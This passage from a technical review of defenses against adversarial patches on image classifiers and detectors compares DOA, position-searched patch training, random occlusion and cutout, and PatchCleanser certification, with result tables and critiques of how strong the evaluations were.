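For the ten-person face classifier, the rectangles measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 10% of the area. Training on them reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 98.9% for the normal network to between 97.4% and 98.7% for four DOA versions.

Wu and colleagues found that DOA was far more robust than noise training against adversarial eyeglass frames. The exhaustive search did slightly better than the gradient-guided one. The shape of the training rectangle made little difference as long as PGD ran for enough steps. Li and Ji repeated the experiment with the same ten people. After 300 attack steps, accuracy was 85.9% for the network trained with the exhaustive search, 81.9% for the one trained with the gradient-guided search, and 0% for the normal network.

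The third test used universal square patches pasted at random positions. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained with 50 PGD steps, by the share of the image the patch covers.

| Training rectangle | Position search | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| 100 × 50 | Exhaustive | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
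| 100 × 50 | Gradient-guided | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 24.6% |
| 70 × 70 | Exhaustive | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| 70 × 70 | Gradient-guided | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% |

All four DOA networks remain robust to patches covering up to 15% of the image, 1.5 times the area of the training rectangles. Wu and colleagues described DOA as highly robust even at 20%, but accuracy at that size ranges from 57.5% to 92.2%, and no rectangle or search method is consistently best. At 25%, all four networks misclassify most faces. The patches were also fairly weak attacks because they were universal.

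The task was also easy, because the convolutional layers came from a network already trained to recognize the 2,622 people in the VGGFace collection, including the ten in the experiment.

### From rectangles to glasses and stickers

The main claim for DOA is that a network trained only on rectangles also resists attacks of other shapes. The experiments support this for adversarial glasses and scattered small stickers, the two attacks that matter most here. Neither appeared in the training images, but the best version of DOA still raised accuracy under each by at least 59 points.

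Wu and colleagues tried three more shapes on both tasks: a group of triangles with a circle, one large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face. DOA was also robust to these shapes. In all of these face tests, the adversarial area was smaller than the training rectangle or about the same size, so the results are better evidence of robustness to shape than to size.

The rectangle's position may partly explain the defense's success against adversarial glasses. In the examples Wu and colleagues show, the rectangle landed on the eyes and upper lip, where covering a face also makes it harder for people to recognize. If the search often chose the eyes, the network trained on much the same region that the glasses cover. An attack on an area the gray rectangle rarely covers would be a stronger test of the claim.

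Training on rectangles did not protect the face networks against faint noise. Under PGD noise with a limit of 8 on the 256-level scale, the normal network and all four DOA networks had 0% accuracy. DOA helped somewhat on traffic signs, where the DOA networks had 39% to 47% accuracy and the normal network had 24.7%.

### What simulated attacks can establish

Wu and colleagues argued that robustness to their simulated attacks is a lower bound on robustness to real ones, because a real attacker also has to cope with changing viewpoints and imperfect printing. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition. They reason that an attack on the digital image has fewer constraints and more possible solutions.

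This reasoning holds for the best possible digital attack, but PGD only approximates that attack. When Li and Ji repeated the experiment, the exhaustively trained face network's accuracy under the glasses attack was 89.8% after 100 steps, 87.8% after 200 and 85.9% after 300, and it was still falling when the test ended. Rao and colleagues needed 1,000 steps to expose the weakness of their CIFAR10 network, so the true figure for the glasses may be well below 85.9%.

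A photograph can also contain difficulties unrelated to the attack, such as glare, blur or a turned head. If DOA made the network worse at handling these, the simulation would not show it, and only tests with printed objects could.

### Tests on other networks

Four later groups ran DOA themselves, and their results differ widely. Li and Ji repeated the original two tasks and came close to the original stop-sign figures, with 90.8% for the exhaustive search and 82.8% for the gradient-guided one. They also trained the method on ImageNet, with a VGG19 classifier and only ten training images per class. Under LAVAN, an attack that places visible noise in a small region, patches covering 5% of the image cut a normal network's accuracy to 0.1%, while DOA with the exhaustive search kept 50.6%. But clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 62.0%, a much larger drop than on faces or signs.

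Their own method, which trains the classifier against the generator, did better on every attack, with 94.9% accuracy under the glasses, 94.6% under the stickers and 53.2% on ImageNet. They attribute this to choosing position and content jointly. But they also trained the face network for 1,000 epochs, compared with Wu and colleagues' five, so the better choice of position may not be the only reason.

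Tong and colleagues, who include two of DOA's three designers, retrained five face networks with DOA to recognize 100 people. Before retraining, attacks with glasses, stickers or a face mask succeeded at least 94% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. After retraining, the VGGFace network, the same type as in the original experiments, was more than 70% accurate against glasses and stickers. The stickers covered about 20% of the image, which is good evidence that DOA can protect against patches larger than the training rectangles. Face masks with a grid of colored squares still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. On FaceNet, the success rate of mask attacks fell from 100% to 24%, but DOA helped much less against glasses and stickers. Each person had a single test photograph, so each percentage is based on 100 images.

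DOA did very badly in two other tests. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, applied it to MobileFaceNet, a compact network, again with 100 people. Clean accuracy fell from 89.4% without a defense to 80.1%, and accuracy was only 3.2% under the glasses attack and 24.6% under the sticker attack. Hiding part of the face isn't enough to explain the 3.2%, because a normal network still recognized 64.2% of the faces when they masked out exactly the area of the glasses.

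The same DOA network scored only 30.8% under randomly generated rectangles, against 14.1% for the undefended one. It should have done much better if it had learned its training task, unless these rectangles were far larger than the ones it trained on. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to train MobileFaceNet this way than of whether protection transfers from rectangles to glasses.

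*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang et al., 2024) used DOA as a baseline for face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. With glasses covering 8% of the image, attackers trying to avoid recognition succeeded 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack. Clean accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 79.6%.

It is unclear how strong their baseline was. The main text gives 10 PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, but an appendix gives the original default settings. The main text's settings can change a pixel by at most 20 levels, compared with 200 for one of the original settings, 50 steps of 4 levels. If the main text is right, the network trained on rectangles that were barely adversarial. A 2025 follow-up, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, fine-tuned the same type of network with the original defaults as its DOA baseline.

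## Moving the training patch to the model's weakest spot

DOA fixes the rectangle's position before it optimizes the pattern. Rao and colleagues instead move the patch while optimizing its pattern. They also trained the same network on patches at one fixed position, at random positions, and at positions the attack found by searching. Training at the fixed position worked badly. Searching for the worst position helped, but on one of their two datasets, using the same computation to optimize the pattern helped more.

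### One step of the attack

The attack is PGD on the patch pixels, with a position update at the end of every step.

1. Record the loss with the current patch, then update its pixels as in ordinary PGD.
2. Shift the updated patch by 2 pixels, run the network again and record the new loss. A full search tries all four directions, and a random-direction search tries just one.
3. If the highest of these trial losses exceeds the loss from step 1, move the patch to that position. Otherwise leave it where it is.

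As an example of one step, with invented losses, suppose the patch's top left corner is at row 2, column 12 of a 32 × 32 image, counting from 0. The loss there is 1.20, so the network gives the true label a probability of about 30%. After the pixel update, the full search tries the new pattern in four places and finds a loss of 1.10 after a shift up, 1.31 down, 1.28 right and 1.45 left. The left shift gives the highest loss, which is also above 1.20, so the patch moves to column 10. The probability of the true label is now about 23%.

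A random-direction search that drew "right" would have moved the patch to the right, since 1.28 also exceeds 1.20. If it had drawn "up", the patch would have stayed in place.

The search is crude in two ways. It compares the trial losses, which use the updated pattern, with a loss measured before the update. In the example, the new pattern might have reached 1.50 at the old position, in which case moving left was a mistake. The attack doesn't check this because it would take one more run of the network. The algorithm also applies the rule protecting the center of the image only after it has picked the best direction. If the shift down had scored highest, the patch would have stayed where it was, because at row 4 it would overlap the protected area and the algorithm does not fall back on the next best direction.

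### Fixed, random and searched positions

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from scratch for 200 epochs on each of two datasets, CIFAR10 and GTSRB. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and they used 35,600 of its images for training. An 8 × 8 patch has 625 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image. The rule against covering the central 10 × 10 pixels leaves 336 of them, all in a band along the edges.

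They trained one network for each of four ways of placing the patch. The fixed patch always sat near the top left corner. The random patch started at a new random position each time and stayed there. The other two also started at random positions but then moved, one by random-direction search and the other by full search. Every training attack used 25 steps and a single start.

For the test, they attacked 1,000 CIFAR10 images and 1,273 traffic signs with the full search. As before, an image counted as robust only if the attack failed on all 33 restarts. The table gives the share of images misclassified, so lower is better.

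| Patch during training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Random-direction search | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Full search | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on a patch in one place did little to protect the rest of the image. The most extreme case was traffic signs, where even a normally trained network misclassified only 12.5% of signs when the patch was fixed near the corner, but 95.4% under the random-position attack. The sign usually fills the middle of the picture, so the network probably relied little on the corner and learned almost nothing from training there. Under randomly placed patches, the network trained on the fixed position did worse than one trained on unoptimized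 random patches. Rao and colleagues suggested that position may matter more than content on this dataset.

Moving the patch from a fixed to a random position reduced the error most on both datasets. Full search then reduced it by another 18 points on CIFAR10 and 6 points on GTSRB. Random-direction search did as well as full search on GTSRB but brought almost no gain on CIFAR10.

Searching for the patch position makes less difference in an attack than in training. Against the CIFAR10 network trained on random positions, adding the full search to the attack raised the error from 60.9% to 63.3%. An attacker with 33 restarts already tries up to 33 of the 336 starting positions, so the search adds less. A training attack has only one start per image, so without a search the network rarely trains on a position where it is especially weak.

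### Why clean accuracy survived

The patch-trained networks classified clean images about as well as the normal one, even though adversarial training on faint noise usually lowers clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues expect that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with learning the clean ones. They add that the patches may act as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of its training images. They did not test either idea.

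The protected center probably helped preserve accuracy. Rao and colleagues found that they needed it to avoid a significant drop. Zhong and Liu allowed patches anywhere in the image, and their patch-trained networks lost accuracy. On CIFAR10, clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.5% after training on 5 × 5 patches, which are smaller than the patches in the experiments above. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 83.0% to 80.0% after training on 14 × 14 patches. The training methods differ in other ways, so the position rule may explain only some of the loss.

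### The same budget for every method

Searching for a position takes extra computation. Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A random-direction search adds one forward pass per step, and a full search adds four. In the main experiment, the full search therefore used 125 forward passes per training image, compared with 25 for random placement.

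Rao and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave every training attack 50 forward passes. That allowed 50 steps with random placement, 25 with the random-direction search and 10 with the full search. The table combines both experiments, which both used the full-search attack as the test. The column of total passes includes backward passes, which Rao and colleagues did not count.

| Patch during training | Steps | Forward passes | Total passes | CIFAR10 error | GTSRB error |
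|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 25 | 25 | 50 | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Full search | 10 | 50 | 60 | 56.5% | 23.2% |
| Random-direction search | 25 | 50 | 75 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Random position | 50 | 50 | 100 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Full search | 25 | 125 | 150 | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR10, training with 50 steps at a random position produced the most robust network, even though training with 25 steps of full search used 50% more passes in total. Doubling the number of steps reduced the error by 27.6 points, more than full search did at 25 steps.

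On GTSRB, the order was different. The random-direction search halved the error of random placement with the same number of forward passes and fewer passes in total. With more steps at a random position, the error rose from 16.4% to 20.0%, though with one network per setting, a difference of that size could come from chance in training.

The equal budget counted only forward passes, so random placement got 50 gradient updates of the pattern and the full search got only 10. This was somewhat unfair to the position searches, since ten updates may not be enough to build a strong pattern. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a study of attacks that change few pixels, later ran the same attack with a step size of 0.05. If the training also used that value, ten steps could change a pixel by at most 0.5, half the range from black to white.

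The comparison doesn't include 50 steps with a full search. If more steps and a position search each help separately, that combination should give the most robust network on CIFAR10, though it would take 300 passes per image. The experiments show that the training patch has to appear in many places and that a position search helps when the number of steps stays the same, but they don't show that a search is the best use of a limited number of passes.

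Results on the two datasets may differ because patch position matters more for traffic signs. A corner patch fooled the normal CIFAR10 network 99.9% of the time but did little harm on traffic signs. The training attack gains more from a better pattern when a patch works almost anywhere, but searching for a position is worth the extra computation when only some positions are dangerous, because a random start will often miss them. Rao and colleagues also called their search greedy and expected more efficient ones to scale better.

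### Changing only the position

In the experiments above, the pattern and the position change together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the pattern fixed. It places an ordinary image, such as a cartoon sticker, on photographs of faces and lets the attacker choose only the image's position and rotation. The image cannot cover the facial features, so that the person stays recognizable.

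Training uses a second network that takes a face image and outputs a probability distribution over patch positions, made up of five overlapping bell curves. The distribution favors positions that raise the recognition network's loss, and a penalty keeps it from shrinking to a single point. At each step, positions are drawn from the distribution and the recognition network trains on faces with the patch at those positions, so it trains on many bad positions for each face instead of one.

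The table shows the success rate, in percent, of their attack that looks for the single best position, so lower is again better for the defender.

| Training | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.3 | 36.7 |
| Stickers at random positions | 59.4 | 7.8 |
| Stickers at optimized positions | 1.6 | 0.0 |

On FaceNet, training with random patch positions gave weak protection, while optimized positions stopped nearly every attack. Li and Ji's generator, which also chooses positions for each image, did about as well in the same test, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, so the protection does not depend on the five bell curves. On ArcFace, random positions already stopped most attacks. A different attack by Wei and colleagues adapts the whole distribution to the target, and its success rate fell from 53.2% to 2.2% with random positions and 1.4% with optimized ones.

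These attacks are weaker than those on CIFAR10 because the attacker can query the network but not see its gradients. The test faces also came from the collection Wei and colleagues had used to fine-tune the classifiers, which may have made every kind of training look better than it would on new photographs.

### How few positions it takes

A fixed patch can cause many more errors when it is placed well. Kimhi and colleagues pasted ready-made patches onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel position and recorded a normal ResNet-50's prediction at each one. The "plate" patch, which covers 5% of the image, caused an error in at least one position on 84% of images, compared with 39% when placed at random. For a patch meant to produce the answer "electric guitar", the figures were 94% and 32%.

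Even patches of 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, caused an error in at least one position on about 70% of images. Some of these errors are less alarming than they look, because the patch could cover the object, and because an attacker who can try thousands of positions will sometimes succeed on an image that the network barely recognized.

These positions are not easy to find. When Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network to place the larger "plate" patch over the main object, the patch succeeded on 46% of images, 7 points more than with random placement but far below 84%. A training attack that places patches at random, or by a simple rule about where the object is, will therefore miss many of the positions that a patient attacker would find.

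Position matters less as the patch grows. Li and Ji attacked normally trained networks, comparing positions chosen by their generator with random ones. On faces, choosing the position raised the attack's success rate by 17.6 points with patches covering 2% of the image and by 3 points with patches covering 10%. On traffic signs, the gains were 4.7 and 0.8 points. Since the patch patterns were optimized for each image, a large patch could usually fool the network from any position.

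### Steps, restarts and inflated scores

A short attack makes a network look more robust than it is, as the jump from 16.8% to 57.2% between 50 and 1,000 steps showed. It can also hide differences between networks. The table gives CIFAR10 errors under the full-search attack, first with 50 steps and three restarts, then with all 33 restarts.

| Patch during training | Short attack | Complete attack |
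|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Fixed position | 48.4% | 85.1% |
| Random position | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Random-direction search | 26.0% | 62.8% |
| Full search | 24.4% | 45.1% |

The last three networks are within 1.6 points of each other under the short attack, but under the complete attack the one trained with the full search is about 18 points ahead of the other two. A developer who ran only the short attack would have concluded that searching for positions was a waste of time.

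The benefit of longer runs over more restarts depends on the network's weakness. Three restarts of 1,000 steps and 30 restarts of 100 steps both use 3,000 gradient steps per image. When the attack placed patches at random, without searching for better positions, the long runs produced an error of 57.2% on the network trained on random positions, and the short runs only 33.0%. On the network trained on a fixed position, the results were close, at 73.9% and 71.2%. This is probably because each restart draws a new position. A network trained with patches in only one place is easy to fool from a new position, whereas one trained with patches everywhere is hard to fool until the attacker has found an unusually good pattern.

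Noise attacks level off much sooner than patch attacks, and even a huge number of restarts lowers accuracy by only a few more points. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), the accuracy of a noise-trained CIFAR10 network under PGD fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps. Adding 1,000 restarts, on a subset of 1,000 images, brought it down to 52.9%. Someone used to testing against noise could easily stop a patch attack far too early.

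Even the complete attack of Rao and colleagues may be too weak. Zhong and Liu compared it with their own attack, which keeps a score for every possible position, uses the gradient to update all the scores at once, and puts the patch wherever the score is highest. The patch can therefore jump across the image, while the older attack moves it only a few pixels at a time. If the patch stays in the same position for three steps without success, the new attack resets the scores to random values.

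Both attacks left normally trained networks with accuracy below 3%, but they differed noticeably on the networks that Zhong and Liu had trained against patches. The figures below are accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Patch-trained network | No attack | Sliding patch | Jumping patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, one 5 × 5 patch | 89.5% | 73.1% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 patch | 80.0% | 73.0% | 41.2% |

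Testing with only the older, sliding patch would have overestimated the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy under attack by 32 points. The newer, jumping patch is not always stronger, though. It reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet-100 network trained against scattered single pixels to 15.4%, while the sliding patch reduced it to 10.2%. It makes sense to run both attacks and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both.

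A search without gradients can also come close to the sliding patch. *Sparse-RS* makes random changes to the patch's pattern and position and keeps those that help the attack. It starts with position jumps of up to three quarters of the image's width and gradually shrinks them. With 20 × 20 pixel patches and 10,000 queries per image, it fooled a normal ImageNet ResNet on 79.5% of images. The attack of Rao and colleagues, with full access to the gradients and 1,000 steps, fooled it on 82.2%. The gap was wider on a VGG network, where Sparse-RS reached 87.8% and the gradient attack 98.3%.

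The errors of 45.1% on CIFAR10 and 10.4% on GTSRB are probably lower limits. A stronger attack could also change the ranking of the training methods, because the search used for testing was the same one that generated some of the training patches.

### Universal patches and heatmaps

Rao and colleagues also tested whether training on image-specific patches protects against universal ones. They optimized a universal patch on the last 1,000 CIFAR10 test images, choosing random positions at the start and then holding them fixed. For one target class, the robust test error was 74.8% on the normal network and 9.1% on the network trained with the full search. The latter network misclassifies 8.8% of clean images, so the patch added almost no errors.

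This evidence is encouraging but thin. Rao and colleagues reported the figures for only one class, and other researchers later found universal patches that defeat image-specific training.

They also drew heatmaps of how often the patch finished at each position. For each network, they ran the full-search attack for ten steps from 1,000 starts, an average of about three for each of the 336 allowed positions. On the normal network, a patch could cause an error from nearly anywhere in the band around the center. On the patch-trained networks, successful patches clustered in a few places, and many of the positions where the search ended caused no error.

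None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded against the network trained with the full search. But ten steps is a very short attack, so the heatmap may be empty only because the attack stopped too soon.

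## Random occlusion and cutout as a cheap substitute

Generating patches during training takes a lot of computation. The 25-step attack that Rao and colleagues used adds 50 passes through the network for every patched training image. Covering part of the image with something random adds no passes, and many developers already do it to improve accuracy on clean images. It makes models better at recognizing partly hidden objects, but leaves them nearly as easy to fool with an optimized patch.

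### What goes into the covered area

Cutout, the simplest version, fills a fixed-size square around a random point in the training image with the dataset's average color. According to *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), the square may extend past the edge of the image. Random erasing also varies the width and height of the covered rectangle. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to the pixels in the square instead of replacing them.

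CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a piece of a dog photograph covers 14% of a cat photograph, the training label is 86% cat and 14% dog.

All of these methods force a network to use more than an object's most distinctive part, so that losing any one part does less harm. The networks also learn to handle the kind of damage they train on. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), house-number classifiers trained on images with black rectangles beat both a baseline and classifiers adversarially trained with PGD by more than 10% on test images with such rectangles. Cutout improved clean accuracy on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 but reportedly not on ImageNet, according to *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019).

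### Hiding evidence and adding false evidence

A patch can do harm by hiding what lies under it and by showing the network a pattern that counts as strong evidence for a wrong answer. A gray square on a stop sign only hides evidence, whereas the toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues placed beside a banana worked entirely by adding false evidence.

Random occlusion trains the network mainly against the first harm. In the notation used earlier, with $\tilde{x}$ for the patched image, it minimizes

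$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m,d}\,L(f(\tilde{x};w),y).$$

Random occlusion minimizes the average loss over patches, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst patch. The average can be low even if a few patterns cause very high loss, because training almost never draws those patterns.

A simplified example shows how rarely random patches are adversarial. Suppose the evidence for a wrong class is a weighted sum of the 192 values in an 8 × 8 color patch, and every weight is either +1 or −1. If the values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{192/12}=4$. An attacker who sets each value to 0 or 1 to match the sign of its weight moves the sum $192\times\tfrac12=96$ from its mean, or 24 standard deviations, which random training patches would never come close to. Real networks are not linear, but an attacker who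 follows the gradient gains in the same way, by changing every pixel value in the direction that favors the wrong class.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker et al., 2026) measured the harm from covering part of a person separately from the added harm of optimizing the patch. On clean images, YOLOv10's average precision for people was 0.59, averaged over several overlap thresholds and so stricter than AP50. Covering part of about half the people with plain gray squares lowered it to 0.52. Optimized patches of the same size lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, even though most of the detectors in that experiment had already been trained on earlier patches.

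In aerial images of vehicles, a patch's pattern also matters more than the occlusion it causes. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), optimized patches cut a detector's mean average precision from 34.15% to between 6.38% and 13.50%, while control patches generally did less damage.

### Random patches on CIFAR10 and traffic signs

Rao and colleagues tested random occlusion directly by training the same small network as in their other experiments on images with patches of random values at random positions. The patches were the same size as in their adversarial training and avoided the same central area. The network's clean error was slightly lower than with normal training, at 9.1% against 9.7% on CIFAR10 and 2.0% against 2.7% on traffic signs.

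The CIFAR10 network trained on random patches was then attacked with optimized patches at random positions. After 10 attack steps it misclassified 54.7% of images, against 96.9% for the normal network, but its error rose to 76.1% at 25 steps, 93.8% at 100 and 97.5% at 1,000. Using 30 restarts instead of three, at 100 steps each, raised the error to 99.4%. Training on random patches had made harmful patterns slower to find but had not removed them. The network trained on optimized patches had an error of 57.2% after 1,000 steps.

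The table gives the errors after all 33 restarts.

| Patches during training | CIFAR10, fixed attack | CIFAR10, random position | CIFAR10, full search | GTSRB, fixed attack | GTSRB, random position | GTSRB, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Random values | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Optimized, random position | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |

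Training with random patches gave practically no protection on CIFAR10. On traffic signs, it reduced the error by 26 points against randomly placed patches and by 19 points against attacks that search for a good position. Training with optimized patches reduced the error by more than 80 points under both attacks.

Traffic signs probably gain more because the identifying symbol is in the middle of the picture. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) covered GTSRB images with one blank 9 × 9 square at a time and tested a normally trained network on them. The network's error was about 3% with squares at the border and 50% to 59% with the four squares over the center. A network can therefore learn to give little weight to the border, where Rao and colleagues put all their patches, without losing much accuracy.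 CIFAR10's animals and vehicles often reach into the border, so a network that ignored it would lose useful evidence.

If this explanation is right, the gain should shrink when the patch can also cover the symbol. Saxena and colleagues allowed this when they attacked two networks trained on signs covered by pairs of blank squares. Their optimized patches covered 2.4% of the image and were placed at random positions, including the center. With this training, accuracy under attack fell from 76.1% to 70.0% for a small network trained from scratch, and rose from 76.6% to 80.7% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each network only once, so differences of this size could be chance. The attack also ran only once per image, for 100 steps, and a longer attack would probably lower all four figures.

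Their masks were blank and covered every training image, while Rao and colleagues used random values on only part of the data, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the center. In both experiments, hiding parts of a sign during training gave at best a modest improvement against optimized patches.

### CutMix and noise patches against universal patches

In *Meta Adversarial Training*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) tested whether random occlusion at least stops universal patches, which are weaker than image-specific ones. They used 24 × 24 pixel patches on the 64 × 64 pixel photographs of Tiny ImageNet, covering about 14% of each image. They trained one network with CutMix and another with PatchUniform, which is Patch Gaussian with uniform instead of Gaussian noise.

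Metzen and colleagues optimized each universal patch for 2,500 steps, starting from random values or a piece of a real image, and repeated this for many combinations of step size and momentum. They also tried patches without fine detail and patches that had worked on the same network earlier in training. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Clean images | Strongest universal patch |
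|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 2% |
| CutMix | 57% | 2% |
| PatchUniform | 57% | 2% |

Both augmentations improved clean accuracy by two points but left the network as vulnerable to patches as before. A network trained on a changing set of universal patches kept 53% accuracy under patches of the same size, so most of the objects were still recognizable and occlusion alone cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. Metzen and colleagues concluded that these augmentations make networks more robust to occlusion but are unlikely to help against universal patches.

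CutMix replaces part of a training image with a piece of an image from another class and mixes the labels in proportion to area. This trains the network to limit the piece's influence to its share of the image, which might have made CutMix seem the most promising of these methods. But the network apparently learned to do this only for pieces of ordinary photographs, where a small piece of a dog is weaker evidence than a whole cat. If it had learned to do so for any content, a patch covering 14% of the image could not have outweighed the rest.

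### Occlusion training for detectors

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, found the same for a detector. They trained two versions of YOLOv5 on COCO, one with augmentation meant to make it robust to ordinary occlusion, which included replacing parts of the image with random noise. They then optimized 25 hiding patches against each version. The patches hid 60.0% of objects from the normal detector and 59.3% from the augmented one.

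These figures include objects that the detector would have missed without a patch, and the normal detector's recall on clean images was only 0.596, so the patches caused just part of the 60%. Still, if the augmentation had helped, the two figures should have been further apart.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether resistance to random noise carries over to optimized patches, this time on a detector trained on a fixed set of 50 patches. Patches of random noise hid 52.5% of objects from the normal detector and 17.8% from the patch-trained one. New patches optimized against the patch-trained detector still hid 58.8%, compared with 62.1% for the normal detector. Testing only with noise would therefore have greatly overstated how much the training helped.

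The 17.8% is doubtful. The patch-trained detector had an average precision of 0.755 on images with the training patches and 0.468 on clean images, but patches should not make objects easier to find. The detector may have learned that a patch marks an object's location, which Bayer and colleagues warn can happen when too many training objects carry patches. Or the test images may have overlapped with the training images. Neither problem would make the new patches look more dangerous than they are, so the gap between noise and optimized patches remains.

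### Where random masking is useful

Training with random masking helps networks handle occlusion when nobody is optimizing the covered area. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing people by their veins, tested networks on images with randomly placed square holes that covered up to half the picture. Networks trained with cutout, CutMix and the related method PuzzleMix kept stable accuracy as the holes grew, while those trained with other augmentations got worse quickly. The same training could help a camera that often sees people behind railings or signs behind branches.

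Random masking during training can also help against patches when another component covers the patch before classification. A blank square over the whole patch removes the false evidence but leaves a hole in the image, which the classifier must tolerate.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defense that works with any classifier. It uses a set of blank masks arranged so that, wherever a patch up to a chosen size appears, at least one mask covers it completely.

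1. Apply each mask to the image in turn and record the classifier's answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and apply every second mask on top of it.
3. If all the answers with two masks agree with that mask's first answer, return it.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the chosen size can make the defense give a wrong label. One of the first masks must cover the patch completely and give the correct label, so the first round can't agree on a wrong one. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks also covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round because its first mask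 has already removed the patch from all its second-round images.

The share of test images that meet this condition is called certified accuracy. Unlike the accuracies in the attack tests above, it is a lower bound that holds against any attack using a single patch no larger than the chosen size. It depends entirely on how well the classifier handles images with two masked regions, so training on masked images raises it directly. The original recipe fine-tunes the classifier with two cutout squares per image.

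Even here, choosing masks by their effect on the loss works better than placing them at random. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the masks that raised the loss most in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*. Their "greedy" method tries every first mask, keeps the worst, then searches for the worst second mask to add. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet with nine masks, against patches covering 3% of an ImageNet image or 2.4% of a CIFAR10 image. The second column counts the extra forward passes per training image.

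| Masks during training | Extra passes | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 45.1% | 71.0% |
| Over the most influential region | 4 | 46.9% | 75.1% |
| Greedy search | 26 | 51.2% | 79.2% |
| All pairs tried | 45 | 51.6% | 79.7% |

Searching for bad masks helps for the same reason that optimizing patches does. The guarantee fails if even one pair of masks fools the classifier. But there are only 45 pairs to try, compared with a practically unlimited number of patch patterns, so random masks already come within about 9 points of the exhaustive search.

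Saxena and colleagues show that this kind of defense depends heavily on how the classifier is trained. On traffic signs, PatchCleanser with normally trained networks certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images, because a mask over the center can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Training the networks on images covered by pairs of the defense's own masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The baseline left out PatchCleanser's usual cutout training, so ordinary cutout would probably have produced some of that gain.

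Under optimized patches, mask training raised the defended accuracy of the ResNet-50 from 74.6% to 85.7% and that of the smaller network from 72.8% to 80.9%. It had lowered the smaller network's accuracy without the defense, so training that hurts an undefended network can still help once the masks have removed the patch.

Liu and colleagues used masked training in a similar way for face recognition. Their defense first locates the patch with a separate network and blanks it out. They trained the recognition network with masks of varied shapes rather than cutout's rectangles, because real patches have many shapes.

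Masking defenses save computation in training but need more at inference. With the 36 masks that Saxena and colleagues used, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times on an image when all the predictions agree, and up to 666 times when they do not.

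## Learning a changing set of universal patches

A printed sticker has to be a universal patch, so the obvious defense is to train on universal patches. However, making a good one takes too long to do from scratch at every training step. Meta adversarial training (MAT), by Metzen and colleagues, instead keeps a pool of universal patches and improves them gradually while the network trains.

### Why universal patches are expensive

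Let $A(d,x,l)$ be image $x$ with patch $d$ pasted at position $l$. Image-specific training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,l}\big[\max_d L(\theta, A(d,x,l), y)\big],$$

and training on universal patches would minimize

$$\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,l}\big[L(\theta, A(d,x,l), y)\big].$$

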